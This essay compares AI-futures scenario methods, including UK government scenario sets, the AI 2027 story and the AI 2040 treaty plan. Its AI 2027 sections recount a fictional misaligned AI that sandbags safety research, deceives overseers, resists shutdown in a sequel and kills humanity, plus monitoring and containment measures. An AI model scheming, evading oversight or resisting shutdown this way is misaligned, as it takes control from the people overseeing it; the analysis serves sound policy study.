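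The same check exposes a weakness in the first UK set. A scenario called "AI Disrupts the Workforce" combined widespread job losses with an adoption score of only 3 out of 5. When the UK Government revised the set, it raised the score to 5, because job losses on that scale would require a very large number of firms to adopt AI.

A few such rules can remove most of the possible futures. Each incompatible pair rules out a quarter of all combinations, or 8 of the 32. If the five factors were listed in order and no two adjacent factors could both be high, those four rules would leave 13 combinations. The UK team was also left with 13, but its methodology chapter gives only the numbers, so outsiders cannot tell which rules it used or dispute them.

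The Centre for Future Generations published examples of its rules for excluding futures, some of which have little to do with logic. It removed futures with an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments but no automated AI research, because it thought governments would not prioritise AI that highly without the rapid gains from automation. This forecast of government behaviour may be wrong, since fear of a rival's future breakthrough might be enough to start a race. The Centre also removed futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers.

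The four published rules, applied mechanically, would cut the 512 combinations to 210. Staff did most of the further narrowing to ten storylines by grouping similar futures and deciding which ones the set had to include. Morphological analysis makes some choices explicit, but its users still make most of them.

### What the UK changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced its first set, working with the AI Security Institute and the UK's technology ministry. It now has six critical uncertainties and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them. The ends of the scale are the lowest and highest outcomes it considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in mid-2026. A 5 for security means systems mostly do what their operators intend and misuse is less frequent and severe.

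| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, good data and better designs. AI share prices fall, and legal and social limits keep organisations from giving AI much autonomy. Open Frontier has the same level of capability, but open-weight models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, and both businesses and criminals can adapt them cheaply.

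In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved in most decisions, new jobs appear and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, AI has the same capability, but unemployment reaches recession levels. Two American companies supply the AI that most users rely on, and much of the profit leaves Britain. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task from 2029. The leading system has picked up hidden goals in training and controls critical infrastructure, while governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings.

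Two pairs of scenarios have matching capability scores, so readers can see how much depends on other factors. However, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ on all five of the other uncertainties, so comparing them cannot show which one causes the unemployment. The comparison therefore cannot help a finance ministry decide whether to keep people involved in decisions or to break up the AI market. The OECD's variants are better for that purpose because each starts by changing one assumption.

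The first set of uncertainties treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI. Peer reviewers wanted to separate the two, which led to the sixth uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, had dropped job losses because it saw them as only a consequence. The UK choice seems better for a labour ministry, because the same AI could replace workers or help them, depending on what employers do with it.

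The scenarios changed more. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the UK Government no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. Even without big advances, developers could find new uses for existing systems. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, which gives more attention to the benefits of open models and lowers capability from 3 to 1. The 2026 team also added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In 2023, the Government Office for Science had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because its scenarios assume no new UK policy and most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need new policy.

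To make room, the team merged the first set's two most advanced futures into Take-Off. One of them, "AI on a Knife Edge", had scored 4 for safety, but Take-Off scores 1. The new set therefore has no future in which developers keep extremely capable AI under control. A reader could easily conclude that very fast progress always ends badly, although the UK Government never argues this.

The first set became outdated quickly. According to the 2026 report, the 50% time horizon for software tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Agents were already planning and carrying out long tasks, so the old low extreme, AI that only responds to requests, was no longer a plausible description of 2030. The set was also dated January 2024 but not published until April 2025, and it was superseded 14 months later.

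Parts of the new set were out of date when it appeared. Its evidence annex still gives a doubling time of about seven months for the time horizon, but a rise from four minutes to 12 hours in 23 months is one doubling about every three months. In the slowest of its three capability paths, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, which is already more than three working days.

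The list of uncertainties has lasted much better. The UK Government reviewed the five uncertainties from 2023 after nearly three years and kept them with small changes. A department could reasonably keep the same questions for several years but should probably replace the answers every year, at least for capability.

### How a set sorts expert disagreement

Experts who give different dates for advanced AI often disagree on only one or two points, which a set of scenarios can separate. Sarma and colleagues trace most of the dispute to three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

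The capability question is whether developers can reach AGI by giving current designs more computing power and data. People who think so point out that performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Others, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that language models lack an understanding of how the world works and cannot plan properly. A stronger version of this objection is that current systems also cannot invent the designs that would replace them, so progress would depend on people inventing them. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train. The test is whether such models can handle problems unlike anything in their training. Better benchmark scores would not settle the question, since both sides expect them.

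Diffusion is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects through early 2024. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, so a slow start does not rule out a large effect later. People who expect fast diffusion also argue that AGI could solve the problems that slow its own adoption. No present-day statistic can test that claim, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that gradual evidence will resolve the dispute.

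The third question, takeoff, is how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. Some experts expect a gradual takeoff, in which AI speeds up research a little before it speeds it up a lot, and the public can see this happening. The researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Others expect a rapid takeoff, in which automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a company before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more. Data on how much AI research is done by AI would be useful evidence, but most of it belongs to the companies.

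Two answers on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff would give 12 combinations, but Sarma and colleagues describe four positions. The last column of the table shows the closest UK scenario to each. These matches are approximate because the UK scenarios stop at 2030.

| Position | Are current designs enough? | How fast would the economy change? | How fast would AI improve after human level? | Expected date | Closest UK scenario |
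|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Fast | Fast, as AI speeds up research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Take-Off |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Almost, but they need some new inventions | Uncertain | Gradually | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | No | No set view | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later | Slow Burn |
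| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slowly | Possibly fast inside companies | Economic change in the 2040s or later | None |

A scaling maximalist and an economic sceptic could agree on when AGI will arrive and still want very different labour policies. The table also suggests which evidence would change each one's mind. A disappointing $10 billion model should worry the maximalist but not necessarily the sceptic, whose view doesn't depend on current designs succeeding.

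These are ideal types, and many experts hold a mixture of them. Sarma and colleagues compiled them from published work, with language models doing most of the drafting and human researchers directing and checking it. The table is useful for finding where two people disagree, but it can't be used to estimate how many experts hold each position.

The empty cell in the last row is a gap in the UK set. Every scenario with a capability score above 1 has an adoption score of at least 4, so none describes very capable AI that the economy is slow to take up. The UK Government acknowledges that this could happen, for example because of legal barriers or limited access, but lists it as a limitation instead of writing a scenario about it. Some experts are especially worried about one version, in which AI improves rapidly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Outsiders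 may then see little of the danger until the companies decide to release the AI. METR estimates that AI use explained most of a recent speed-up inside Anthropic, which makes this future worth describing.

### Who chooses, and which futures go missing

Which futures get contrasted depends partly on which experts take part. The Centre for Future Generations recruited 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry to keep commercial interests out. This was a sensible precaution, but it also left out the people with the best information about how much AI research is already automated. The UK Government, by contrast, included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM among its outside advisers, alongside academics and policy researchers.

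The same people also contributed to several of these projects. Hamish Hobbs, first author of the OECD paper, advised on both the UK revision and the Brussels study, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, advised the Brussels team and commented on the RAND report. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but it means that readers should not count three scenario sets that all include a stall and a takeoff as three independent opinions. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and can therefore make the same mistakes.

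For the first UK set, a research company asked members of the public to react to the five scenarios, but only after experts had chosen them. Participants put safety above capability and found risks much easier to picture than opportunities. The Government Office for Science conceded that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. Nurses or call-centre workers might have proposed different uncertainties if they had been asked at the start.

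The expert vote could leave out a likely future, because the Office wanted five scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", not necessarily the most likely ones. Suppose the two most likely futures on the shortlist differed only in how widely people used AI. A vote for diversity would probably keep one and replace the other with something more unusual.

The Office replies that it wrote the scenarios to stress-test policy, so they should stretch officials' thinking, even uncomfortably. This is a good defence as long as officials use the scenarios only for testing. It doesn't help a department that has to divide a budget between preparing for mass unemployment and preparing for cyberattacks, because the UK scenarios give no likelihoods.

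Officials then judge for themselves which scenarios matter. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK scenarios, it assumed advanced AI would exist and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the strategic question was how the health service should use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That may be right, but experts disagree most about whether it will exist, and a plan tested only against those three scenarios could waste a lot of money if Slow Burn happened instead.

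Scenario planners have long worried about the opposite habit, in which readers treat the middle scenario as the forecast and pay little attention to the others. The UK report's layout encourages this, because progress "continues" in the middle group, which sounds like the default. Augmented Growth is also the third of the five scenarios and the most comfortable. But the middle group contains two scenarios with very different effects on jobs, so a reader looking for a safe average has to choose between a boom and a slump. The UK report does not test how officials read the scenarios, and the health department's choice suggests that some lean towards the faster futures instead.

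Experts can only vote for futures that are on their list. Morphological analysis can make a set look complete because it covers every combination of the chosen factors, but a factor left off the list is missing from all 32 or 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations relied on outside reviewers to find such gaps, and they found at least one. Its draft Arms Race scenario ended in open conflict, but reviewers argued that the rival powers might settle into a long standoff, so the final version has both endings. The think tank found another gap after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models, and it rewrote an ending of Take-off so that more developers in more countries shared the lead.

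The UK Government tells departments to test their plans against shocks as well as scenarios. A shock can be a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected. In one of its examples, a company pulls ahead at the frontier of AI and the others cannot catch up. These tests are a useful supplement to scenarios, but they only cover shocks that somebody has thought of.

Experts can also exclude futures by accident. One of the Brussels rules removes any future in which there is no international treaty, one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The last two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but both hold if it is Chinese, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. Read literally, the rule therefore removes every future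 in which there is no treaty and a Chinese developer leads by at least a year. The UK set does mention possible Chinese leadership, in its notes on what could follow Slow Burn in the 2030s.

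## Writing one future out in detail

Instead of sorting through 512 combinations, a planner can start from the present, fix one set of assumptions, and keep asking what happens next. The result covers far fewer possibilities than a scenario set, but the planner has to specify who does what, in what order, and why nobody stops them, details that a table of scores from 1 to 5 leaves out.

The research group AI Impacts collected such stories in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). The first of the project's five purposes was to check that abstract views about the future of AI have plausible concrete instances, especially claims that AI could cause human extinction and proposals for keeping it safe. Someone who holds such a view should be able to write down one believable way for it to come true. AI Impacts also hoped the stories would sharpen people's intuitions, reveal recurring themes and cover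 possible futures that had been neglected.

One good story is enough to show that something could happen, but not that it is likely. If a writer fails to produce one, the view may be wrong or the writer may lack imagination. The project's method was to draft a story, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the complaints died down. However, reviewers may also stop complaining because they share the writer's assumptions.

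Daniel Kokotajlo took part in one of the project's workshops. In an interview with jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he recalled that some participants, including him, wrote dated timelines starting from the present. Others wrote something closer to ordinary fiction, such as a day in the life of a woman in 2035 with an AI husband. He thinks his contribution grew into *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast he published in August 2021.

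### Making *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the dated form at much greater length in *AI 2027*. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started again several times. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. The first ending they finished was a disaster, and they added a second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

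About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that five people worked on it nearly full time for more than half a year, whereas his 2021 forecast took perhaps two months of half-time work. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more readable.

Research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security support the main quantities, but the support is uneven. Up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI in the story speeds up AI research, so those trends no longer apply directly. No supplement covers politics. The authors asked think-tank staff, congressional staffers and other policy people what they expected, but nobody knew, so they picked a best guess. In an early draft, SB 1047, a California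 AI safety bill, became law. When the bill failed, they changed the story to one with no meaningful regulation.

At publication, the authors considered 2027, the year in the title, the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

### From automated coding to a vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to help with AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure that help with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how developers train and run AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it.

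Better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of *m* and computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (*m* + 1)/2. The last column of the table applies this formula to the multipliers in the story.

| Date in the story | AI system | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of all AI progress |
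|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Write code under close management | 1.5× | 1.25× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Build and run experiments almost as well as top experts | 3× | 2× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperform the best human coders | 4× | 2.5× |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Do most of the research | 10× | 5.5× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperform every human at AI research | 50× | 25.5× |

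The March step shows how AI 2027 handles bottlenecks. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million such coders at normal speed. Yet the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because the company has limited chips for experiments and Agent-3 is still poor at judging which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 in that judgement, and progress speeds up again.

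The authors dated the later milestones by estimating how long people alone would need to get from one to the next, then shortening that time to allow for AI help. They also allowed for research running out of discoveries. For example, if human researchers would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after ten more years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would hit them in about 37 days.

These estimates are very uncertain. In the story, AI takes a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, and the authors think this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The plot depends heavily on the actual speed. A rival two months behind is a serious threat when a year of research takes a week, but at the slow end Congress and treaty negotiators would have years to act.

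The rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, which keeps DeepCent in the race although it has far fewer chips. By September, DeepCent is two months behind, and OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Training rewarded Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. It now does OpenBrain's research while planning to make its successor loyal to itself.

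The older Agent-3 notices that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been holding back on purpose. Other tools detect Agent-4 thinking about deception at odd moments. None of this is proof, but the safety team wants to shelve it. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company to decide what to do.

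### What separates the two endings

At this point both versions of the story have the same AI, the same evidence and the same rival two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending, a switch of two votes.

After the vote to race, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice. An American and a Chinese AI, both misaligned, talk their governments into an arms build-up and then a peace deal that serves only the AIs. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

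After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them contradicting one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is less useful, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. The President makes up for this by merging the leading American AI projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 researchers have used Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which has the goals they intended.

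The two endings therefore differ at the fork only in the committee's decision, but the better one also depends on several pieces of luck. Agent-4 has to accept its shutdown, and researchers have to find a working training method within about three months. If the method had only seemed to work, the slowdown would probably have ended much like the race. The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028.

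The English reasoning may matter as much as the vote. An AI that thinks in words from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries forward about 17 bits of information with each word. Agent-3 and Agent-4 instead pass their internal numbers back to themselves, which can carry over a thousand times more information but in a form people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that no leading company was known to do this in its best models when they wrote. They say that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more optimistic. That design choice is probably worth watching as closely as the politics for signs of which ending is nearer.

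AI 2027 does not recommend its slowdown ending either. It presents that ending as the most likely way for humans to keep control from that starting point, and the ending leaves a small committee in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two premises of *AI 2027*. Two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, instead of three to nine months, and Agent-4 does not simply accept being switched off. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* relied on both original premises. A company with two close domestic rivals has less time for safety work, and merging the companies would be politically harder.

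### Testing a policy by writing its story

In 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed applying the same method to policy. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for handling AGI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better.

Some proposals fail because they are too vague to turn into events. A writer who turned a call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI into a story would have to decide which countries take part, who runs the training and what happens when they disagree. "Beat China to AGI" is vague too. The writer Gwern asks what the winner would do in the year before China catches up. It could sabotage Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, license the technology to China or just enjoy the economic growth, and people who want to win the race rarely say which.

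Other proposals require an actor to ignore its own interests for no reason. An author may write that countries sign a safety agreement and forget that these countries, which would otherwise be racing, will look for ways to cheat. To avoid this, the author should ask at each step whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what serves it best given what the others are doing. One reader objected that leaders often act out of ego or on a whim, and cited American tariffs and export controls. The AI Futures Project allows for this, but wants the author to state the reason whenever an actor behaves that way.

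The group found an inconsistency in its own work. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best coders. Neither side would trust such a pause without technology to verify it, and much of that technology did not exist. So the group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed what it recommends governments do now. This is better evidence for the method than the other examples, because the writing changed the group's mind about its own plan.

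The AI Futures Project's example about legal liability is less convincing. The group imagines a liability law in the world of *AI 2027* and observes that the law does nothing about Agent-4, because OpenBrain is using the system internally and fears losing to China more than it fears lawsuits. But the law fails because of that story's assumptions. In a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI products, courts would still be working and liability might help a lot. The group concedes this, and adds that a modest policy need not save the world by itself. The policy's advocate should find a story in which it makes a difference and ask how likely that story is.

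The group compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a builder. Having a blueprint does not prove that a firm deserves the contract, but lacking one is a good reason to reject the firm. Scenario planning, as the OECD and UK Government practise it, covers several futures so that a department can prepare for each, while scenario scrutiny examines one plan to find where it would fail.

The group also lists several drawbacks to writing out one future in detail. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles. Readers can't easily tell which parts the author is sure of, since it would be awkward to write in a story that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Authors can also become attached to the one future they have worked out, so the group advises choosing policies that would work in others too.

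### *AI 2040*, a plan told as a story

The AI Futures Project tested its own proposals in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The plan is a recommendation, but the project intends the effects that follow from it as predictions. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" rather than one.

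The story depends on a deal between the United States and China in 2029. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how it would work. Only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can jointly control where new chips go. They trace existing chips through sales records and by finding the data centres, which are hard to hide because they are huge and use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Nearly all the chips then go into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

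From the early 2030s, companies train better AI under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together. They also publish their research, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling once AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Guards, slow network connections and monitoring by other countries' AI keep these systems inside their data centres, where they work on alignment and much else. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident in the AI, governments give it the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches, while people continue to make policy. Superintelligence comes soon after.

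The scenario also needed a reason why the world should not wait longer. One reason is that treaties break down. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last American–Russian limits on nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Another is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous AI that needs a giant data centre today may later need only a university's computers.

*Plan A* estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of China's chips. *AI 2027* used a rough rule that research speed is proportional to computing power. By that rule, a secret Chinese project using the missed chips would need about 67 years to do what all the country's chips could do in one year. *Plan A* more cautiously estimates that a hidden project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

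Working through the good years in detail also exposed a problem that an author who stopped at "AI makes everyone rich" would probably have missed. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow relative to China's by a further factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine, over ten years, enough to restart the arms race. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

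A whole supplement to *Plan A* deals with its assumptions. The table sets out the main ones as they appear in Alexander's account.

| Step | What has to be true | How the authors support it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington proposes a deal | An American president sees the danger and acts wisely | They stipulate it |
| Beijing accepts | China shares the fear of unsafe AI and prefers an enforced tie to losing | They argue from China's interests |
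| Each side checks the other | Inspectors find about 98.5% of existing chips, and monitoring technology is ready within one or two years | They estimate it from how chips are made, sold and used |
| Expert-level AI works under guard | Secure data centres can hold AI that nobody fully trusts | They describe several layers of security, which they expect to fail only against superintelligence |
| Governments use the results well | Voters and politicians listen to good advice | They hope that reliable AI forecasters will persuade them |

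### The objection that nobody would sign

Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed. The comparison is a little unfair to the Chinese side of the story, because the group worked hard to give Beijing selfish reasons to agree, but it is fair about Washington. By the group's own standard, an actor who behaves unusually well needs a reason, and Washington does so only because the plan requires it.

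*AI 2027* makes the difficulty worse. In its race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" In its slowdown ending, the President first chooses to beat China outright. So when the same group was trying to predict what an American government would do, it twice had the United States refuse a deal while ahead. *Plan A* puts the deal earlier, before AI can do all the research, which could make it easier to accept, but the United States is ahead in that story too.

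The authors reply that they consider the plan "plausible enough to aim for", though it is not their best guess about the future. They ask critics to compare it with any other existing plans, not with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. Alexander adds that governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever plan is ready. When Semafor asked whether a more optimistic message would sell better, Kokotajlo said that the goal was careful analysis and that others might craft a more compelling plan.

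This is a reasonable defence of the part of the story that comes after the signing. Any plan supposes that somebody carries it out, and it is useful to know whether a deal would hold if two governments made one. But an official choosing between working for this deal and working for something smaller and more likely needs an estimate of the chance that Washington would sign. The story cannot provide that estimate because the signing is one of its premises.

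Csaba Tóth, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, pointed out that the project leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies, although the government has the legal means and the companies are unpopular. He doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave such technology in private hands. His point is a good one, especially since the President does something close to this in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

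### What role-play adds

An author who writes every character tends to make them all behave as the plot requires. In a role-play exercise, a different person plays each character and tries to win. The AI Futures Project says its tabletop exercises produce stories roughly in equilibrium because each player follows the incentives of an assigned role.

When Kokotajlo's team reached the strangest part of 2027 while writing *AI 2027*, they ran several games before going on. In one of them, Kokotajlo told jasmi.news, players had their advanced AI build a lie detector that worked on people. The American and Chinese governments could then test each other's leaders every day to see whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to trust. The president also used the machine to test officials for loyalty. Many failed, which led to a coup and then a countercoup. Kokotajlo said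 his team had not been thinking about this possibility at all.

The published story hardly uses lie detectors for people. They appear in a footnote and an appendix, where the authors suggest that China would not trust a machine built by American AI and that politicians would not want one. The authors may be right, but they still decide what goes into the text, so a game can surprise them without surprising readers.

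Avin considers role-plays and similar exercises perhaps the most promising way to explore AI futures, provided they are realistic, draw on data and bring several fields together. He observes that predictions by experts from a single discipline tend to fare poorly, partly because each expert considers only some of the factors involved and misses how they affect one another. An economist, a general and an AI researcher playing a game together are more likely to notice these interactions. His survey of methods led to Intelligence Rising, a role-play about the future of AI.

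Games also have weaknesses. A person playing the president for an afternoon has no voters or party to answer to, and knows that nobody will die. If the players all come from the same circle of AI policy people, the surprises they come up with will be similar. And each game is a single run, so the coup in that game shows that lie detectors could destabilise a government, but gives little idea of how often they would.

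### Does detail find errors?

The evidence that writing in detail exposes mistakes consists of examples, some of them good, almost all from people who like to work this way. The missing verification technology is one. Kokotajlo also says that in an earlier, unpublished scenario he had to decide what AI companies a few months behind the leader would do next, and only then realised that they would start calling for regulation. Nobody seems to have compared people who wrote scenarios with people who spent the same time on ordinary analysis, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from writing a scenario.

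The errors in these examples are also mostly of one type, in which two parts of the story did not fit together or an actor had an obvious move that the author had overlooked. Writing out the details is good at exposing such problems because it puts the parts side by side, but it is much worse at exposing a false premise when the rest of the story is consistent with it.

*AI 2027*, for example, puts one American company, OpenBrain, well ahead of the others, and the rest of the plot is consistent with that. At the start of 2026 the AI Futures Project saw that several leading companies were close together, and wrote its new scenario with close rivals. Another year of work on the original story might not have revealed the problem, because a world with one dominant company is as coherent as a world with three. The draft in which the California bill passed was presumably also coherent, and it was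 corrected only because of what happened in California.

A single story also has fewer surprises than real life, because authors and reviewers remove events that seem far-fetched, and some of those events happen anyway. When the AI Futures Project held a contest for other people's scenarios, Kokotajlo marked one entry down because a speech by the Pope led to global governance, and another because superintelligence appeared too suddenly in a normal world. Each judgement is sensible on its own, but applying the same standard to every entry produces a collection of futures in which nothing very odd happens. Yet Kokotajlo calls the chance of his own exact story coming true "extremely small".

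People with different premises could write their own versions, which is the obvious correction and one the authors have repeatedly requested. The contest drew about 15 entries, most of them poor. Kokotajlo would most like to hear from people at AI companies, and would also love optimists to explain in detail how developers will make AI safe and who will decide its goals. A scenario can take much less than half a year to write. In workshops, he has given people three hours to write one, then pinned the results to a wall in order of how fast AI develops in them. Two writers can then find the first date on which their stories differ and, when it arrives, check which story was wrong.

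## What a scenario tells outsiders about its authors' views

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, each had a median AGI date of 2031. They gave that date in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they later wrote with two of their critics and published in Asterisk. That date doesn't show what either expected to happen before 2031, or what would have changed their minds. The scenario shows more of this because its authors had to put events in order and give each one a cause.

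In the story, AI learns to code better than people, then takes over AI research, and only then surpasses people at everything else. Lifland explained this order in an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He thinks AI may improve very quickly once it can do AI research, so the first thing to predict is when it will automate coding. That is why the group's main timelines forecast is about a superhuman coder.

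The story also shows when the authors think it would be too late to act. The AI kills almost everyone in 2030, but Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027. By then the AI is in control and is only waiting until it has enough factories and power plants to manage without people. A reader who knew only the date of the catastrophe would think there were two more years to prevent it.

A technical paper can list several hypotheses, but a story usually has to follow one. The group didn't know what goals a misaligned AI would have, so it described the possibilities in a supplement and used the one it thought most likely in the story. In that version, the AI comes to want things that are useful for almost any goal for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Someone who reads only the story can therefore learn which hypothesis the authors favored, but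 not how little confidence they had in it.

Some of the most useful information about the authors' views is missing from the published scenario. Lifland said they tried for a while to write a better slowdown ending, in which people had more than two or three months to make AI safe, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. *AI 2040*, with its long treaty between the United States and China, looks like a second attempt at the same problem.

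### From March 2027 back to the data

By March 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has AI that outperforms the best human coders. Under the definition in the AI Futures Project's timelines supplement, a company with such a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

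The simpler of the supplement's two models extends METR's trend in time horizons, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's figure is 250 hours, or 1,000 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes about ten doublings, and reaching Lifland's takes about 16.

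Lifland and Jurkovic also needed a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues had found about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about three and a half months from 2024 onward, though the second figure came from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months and gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The table shows when the horizon would reach each target under different assumptions, counting from March 2025.

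| Doubling time | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | January 2031 | September 2034 |
| 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 4.5 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | August 2027 | April 2028 |

These dates don't account for the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough, or for AI's help with its own development. Even so, they show how much the early date depends on judgement. METR's long-run trend gives a date in the 2030s. The 10% figure, which is supported by the least data, brings Lifland's target forward by three years.

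The first row now looks too slow. It gives a horizon of one hour in May 2026, by which time METR had measured a preview of Mythos at more than three hours, though on a revised set of tasks. The other two rows were still too close together for that measurement to show which was more accurate.

Lifland told Filan that the story's date mostly didn't come from the timelines model, although a reader who follows this trail could easily conclude that it did. The group made its forecasts of computing power early and copied them into the story, but the timelines model came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Errors in the model therefore weaken the published case for 2027.

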